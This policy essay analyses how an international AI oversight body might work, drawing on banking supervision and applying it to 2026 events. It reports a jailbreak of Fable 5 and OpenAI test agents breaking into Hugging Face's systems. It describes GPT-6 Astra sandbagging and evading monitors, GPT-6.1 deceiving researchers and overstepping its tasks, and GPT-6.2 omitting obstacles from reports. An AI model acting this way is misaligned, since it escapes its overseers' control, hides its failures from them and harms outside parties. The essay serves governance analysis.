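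Other critics want the government to have a larger role. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues that industry bodies can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls on Congress to create an expert agency that would also deal with competition and data protection.

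Thomas replies that Congress could give an agency high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures, but never has. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies, weakens this argument. It is a private non-profit that can pay well above civil-service rates and collects a levy from companies, but the SEC appoints its board and the audit firms have no vote. An AI supervisor could therefore use the industry's money without letting the industry choose its board.

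### Choices for an international body

Votes weighted by money or computing power would probably make a body more lenient towards American developers. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the United States has about 16% of the votes, enough to block major decisions by itself, since these require 85%. Dreher and Jensen (2007), in *Independent Actor or Agent?*, found that countries that voted with the United States at the UN received IMF loans with fewer conditions. This is moderate evidence that powerful members obtain leniency for their friends, though lending to governments is quite different from testing models.

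The effect of weighted votes would also depend on whether members voted to block releases or to approve them. If the United States had 40% of the votes and blocking a release took two thirds, it could keep any release from being blocked. If approving a release took two thirds, it would need support from other members. Equal votes should make the body stricter, since most countries have no frontier developer to protect. The European Central Bank's supervisory board gives each country's authority one vote, so Malta's counts as much as Germany's. The United States would be unlikely to accept equal votes for AI.

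A host government could also obtain leniency for its own companies by threatening to obstruct the body's work, for example by denying visas. In 1988 the United States refused to let Yasser Arafat in to address the UN, so the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. Basing the body in a country without a frontier developer would reduce the host's motive to interfere, but inspectors would still need to enter American offices and data centres. The evidence here is weak because it consists of isolated disputes, none of which concerned a supervisor's treatment of companies.

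Staff on loan from governments are likely to be more lenient towards companies from their own country. Moderate evidence for this comes from European banks, whose reported risks rose more under teams with more supervisors from other countries. Lent staff may also be too hard on a rival country's companies, or serve their own government in other ways. In the 1990s, governments lent inspectors to the UN commission disarming Iraq. Reports in 1999 that American intelligence had used the commission to spy on Iraq helped destroy its credibility, and its successor employed inspectors directly. Chinese developers would have good reason to fear similar spying by American inspectors.

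Salaries far below those at AI laboratories would probably make an oversight body more lenient unintentionally, because less experienced staff would miss more problems. American states that spent more on training bank examiners gave ratings closer to the stricter federal ones, but this is only a correlation. At Thomas's figure of $1 million per engineer, 100 engineers would cost $100 million a year, more than six times the annual budget of CAISI, the American testing office. The body could hire people from the laboratories for a few years at a time, though some would still own shares in their former employers. A long ban on returning to the industry would limit conflicts of interest but would also put off many of the best candidates.

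A body that relies on a few companies for both money and expertise should face strong pressure to be lenient. If six developers funded it equally, each would provide about 17% of its budget, whereas an equal share among FINRA's members would be about 0.03%. There is strong evidence that a checker becomes lenient when the company it checks can choose and pay it directly. The evidence on pooled industry funding is much weaker, because the central pool in Gujarat was money raised for the experiment, not a levy on the plants. A compulsory levy and a year's reserves would make it harder for a company to threaten the budget. But if developers recalled their lent engineers during a dispute over a release, the body might be unable to find qualified replacements even if it had the money to hire them.

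## Applying the evidence to AI releases of 2026

Most of the evidence that supervisors change how firms behave comes from banking. Some of those findings depend on things banks have that AI developers lack.

### How far the banking evidence carries

A bank supervisor eventually finds out whether it was too lenient, because it can see whether borrowers repay their loans. Researchers could therefore check whether American banks with unusually harsh federal ratings later got into trouble. AI models have no comparable record. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus, and separates problems that nobody has solved from cases where developers fail to follow accepted practice. A supervisor can correct careless practice by enforcing a rule, but it can't settle a scientific dispute that way, and if it backs the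 wrong side, every developer it supervises will make the same mistake.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a score that would work like a bank's risk weights. It multiplies the computing power used to train a model by the model's autonomy and its reach, each rated from 0 to 1. A model trained with 100 units of computing power, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, scores 40. In a sealed test environment, where its reach might be 0.01, the same model scores 0.8. A higher score would require more safeguards, such as independent audits and slower deployment. However, the low score is valid only if the test environment contains the model. Mehta would set a minimum reach for powerful models, but there is little experience on which to base the figure.

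Banks also hold capital to absorb losses, and a supervisor that required too little one year can require more the next. Financial reserves could not undo the theft of a model's parameters or an epidemic. The European studies measured what happened to typical loans, so they provide little evidence about how a central supervisor would handle a single release that could do irreversible harm.

Another difference may make the effect of an AI body larger than the banking studies suggest. When the European Central Bank took over the largest banks, national authorities were already inspecting them under the same rules. Few authorities inspect frontier developers, so an AI body would introduce supervision as well as make it international. The Texas savings institutions that lost nearly all their supervisors in 1983 are a closer comparison, and they took much more risk. A well-staffed national authority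 might have much the same effect as an international one.

The European Central Bank can also rely on courts that all its member countries accept, but an AI body would have no such court in Washington or Beijing. Mehta points out that even banking has no single global supervisor; the Basel Committee sets standards and national authorities apply them. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that such standards worked because countries that ignored them faced real penalties.

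| Finding | What it depends on | How well it applies to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors are more lenient with firms that matter to their own country | A national stake in the firm | Well, since each country has few frontier developers |
| Firms take more risk when almost nobody inspects them | Rules that need inspectors to enforce them | Fairly well |
| Inspectors misreport when the firm chooses and pays them | An inspector's fear of losing the contract | Well for the motive, poorly for the size of the effect |
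| Risky business moves to firms with weaker supervision | Customers who can switch | Well for open-weight models |
| A central supervisor makes firms report more risk | An agreed measure of risk and legal power over the firm | Poorly until both exist |
| Harsher ratings predict later failures | Many firms and frequent, recorded losses | Nobody can test this yet |

### Anthropic's Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on defensive security. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check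 users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government did not explain the security concern in detail in its order and had given only verbal evidence of it.

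Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion. But outsiders could not weigh the government's reasons against Anthropic's, because the government had sent its order as a private letter.

The launch followed an unusual amount of outside testing. The US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Three days after the launch, the US government overrode a decision that its own testers had helped inform. Only ten days earlier, it had issued an executive order ruling out mandatory licensing.

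Anthropic negotiated with officials for more than two weeks. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic also promised designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

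The order affected other developers too. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI complied, but said this should not become the "long-term default". TechCentral reports that the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the government could now use export controls against any developer it found inconvenient.

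Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, then began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much capability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it aids, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low for added capability and breadth. It would probably score high for ease of use, since it seems to have involved little more than asking the model to fix a program's flaws. The June draft had no rule for combining the scores, so Anthropic and the government could have agreed on every score and still disagreed about whether to suspend the model.

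### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

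A body that reviewed only public releases would have had nothing to review, because these agents were running inside OpenAI. Mehta considers internal use one of the least governed parts of AI development. His proposed score would also have been low before the attack if OpenAI had assumed its test environment was secure.

OpenAI protected its products better than it protected this test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not been monitoring every internal run in which models could use tools. An inspector might have found this gap without understanding the models, by comparing a list of runs with access to tools against a list of monitored runs.

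After the break-in, OpenAI paused the runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and later paused some of its main training for two weeks. It also expanded its monitoring. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

A developer that uses the monitoring on all its work needs about 20% more computing power. A common rule would make its rivals bear the same added cost.

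OpenAI also devised a test in which a model faces very difficult hacking tasks but can attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses on its products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests. An outside tester could have discovered this tendency before July with a similar test, but OpenAI thought of this one only after the break-in.

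### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released the model two days later.

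OpenAI itself decided to delay Astra, under its own policy and largely on its own evidence. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). No authority is known to have ordered the delay, although OpenAI was under pressure after the Hugging Face attack and members of Congress were proposing new controls, including an AI Kill Switch Act.

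OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations first and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers access within days. It limited the advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people defending computer systems.

On OpenAI's set of hacking requests designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this improvement, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would get through at least once about 83% of the time. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

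OpenAI also knew that Astra would be harder to monitor than Sol. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because other tests suggested that it was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

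This reasoning is weaker if a model can hide what it is doing from its monitors, because its good behaviour in tests is then less reassuring. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the limitations discussion in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

By the end of September, OpenAI was using Astra to run always-on agents called dots, a new product. In December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had completed 11 tests in AISI's hardest simulated corporate network before a technical problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every test. This evidence is second-hand, but it supports OpenAI's decision to put Astra in a higher category than Sol.

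### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, but shelved it in late September. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

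No government is known to have demanded this either. OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models after further security incidents, and another incident after a launch would have been very embarrassing. OpenAI also had relatively little to lose by waiting, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still a strong model to sell.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's expected stock-market debut. OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. The new model's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The card also reports that the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work, showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests,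 was better at evading monitoring.

OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 for two faults, one of which was that the model reported its own work poorly. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 may still have been better than GPT-6.1. Outsiders cannot tell from these comparisons alone whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed.

### Three versions of an international body

Suppose an international body had existed since the start of 2026, with the United States as a member. The weakest version would only receive developers' incident reports and risk assessments. A stronger version would also test models before public release and publish the results. The strongest could block a release in every member country. The judgements in the table are inferences from the public record, and those about the strongest version are the least certain.

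| Event | Only receives reports | Also tests before release | Can also block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of Fable 5 | No change | Probably no change | Probably allowed |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | Probably no change | Perhaps shorter | Perhaps a correction without a shutdown |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Probably not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | No change | Perhaps slightly later, with more checks on monitoring | Probably later, with defenders getting access first |
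| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No change | No change | No change |
| Release of GPT-6.2 Astra | No change | Perhaps a published comparison with GPT-6.1 | Perhaps delayed until it reported its work better |

Another tester would probably have cleared Fable 5 for launch, since American and British testers had already helped examine its safeguards. It would have been more useful after Amazon's report, when it could have tried the same technique on rival models within days and told every member government whether Fable made an attacker more capable.

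An international body with the power to block Fable would probably have been more lenient than the US government. It would have considered how a block would affect users outside the United States, and its other members would have been unlikely to vote for a ban aimed at their own citizens. This leniency would have been an improvement if the flaw was as minor as Anthropic claimed, but it could have been dangerous if officials knew of something worse. The body could also have made no difference, because the United States would still have had its export controls. TechCentral makes the same point about the American standards body that Demis Hassabis proposes.

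The strongest body would probably have approved GPT-6 Astra if it had to show that the model was unacceptably dangerous to block the release, because Astra seemed better behaved than a model already on sale. If OpenAI had to show that Astra was safe, the weaker monitoring would have been a serious obstacle. During any delay, the body could have let defenders use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

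OpenAI itself found the problems with GPT-6.1. A body with a veto might have made that slightly less likely, by giving the company a reason not to look. The body could reduce this risk by being more lenient about faults a company reports than about faults inspectors discover. The body's own tests would have been most useful in November, when it could have run the same tests on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

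To prevent the Hugging Face break-in, the body would have needed authority over work inside OpenAI. It could then have checked whether the test environment was secure and whether OpenAI was monitoring the agents, and stopped the test if either check failed. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them widely, and inspectors could check that it follows this rule.

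Even the body that only received reports might have helped if developers had been required to report unexplained network traffic as well as confirmed incidents. OpenAI's engineers noticed such traffic in May but missed its importance, and officials reading a short report might have missed it too.

A power to stop internal tests would also hinder safety research, much of which involves running powerful models with access to tools. When OpenAI paused its own work after the break-in, it had to move safety and alignment research, among other work, to more secure systems. It moved that research first, and an inspector ordering a similar pause would need to make the same kind of exception.
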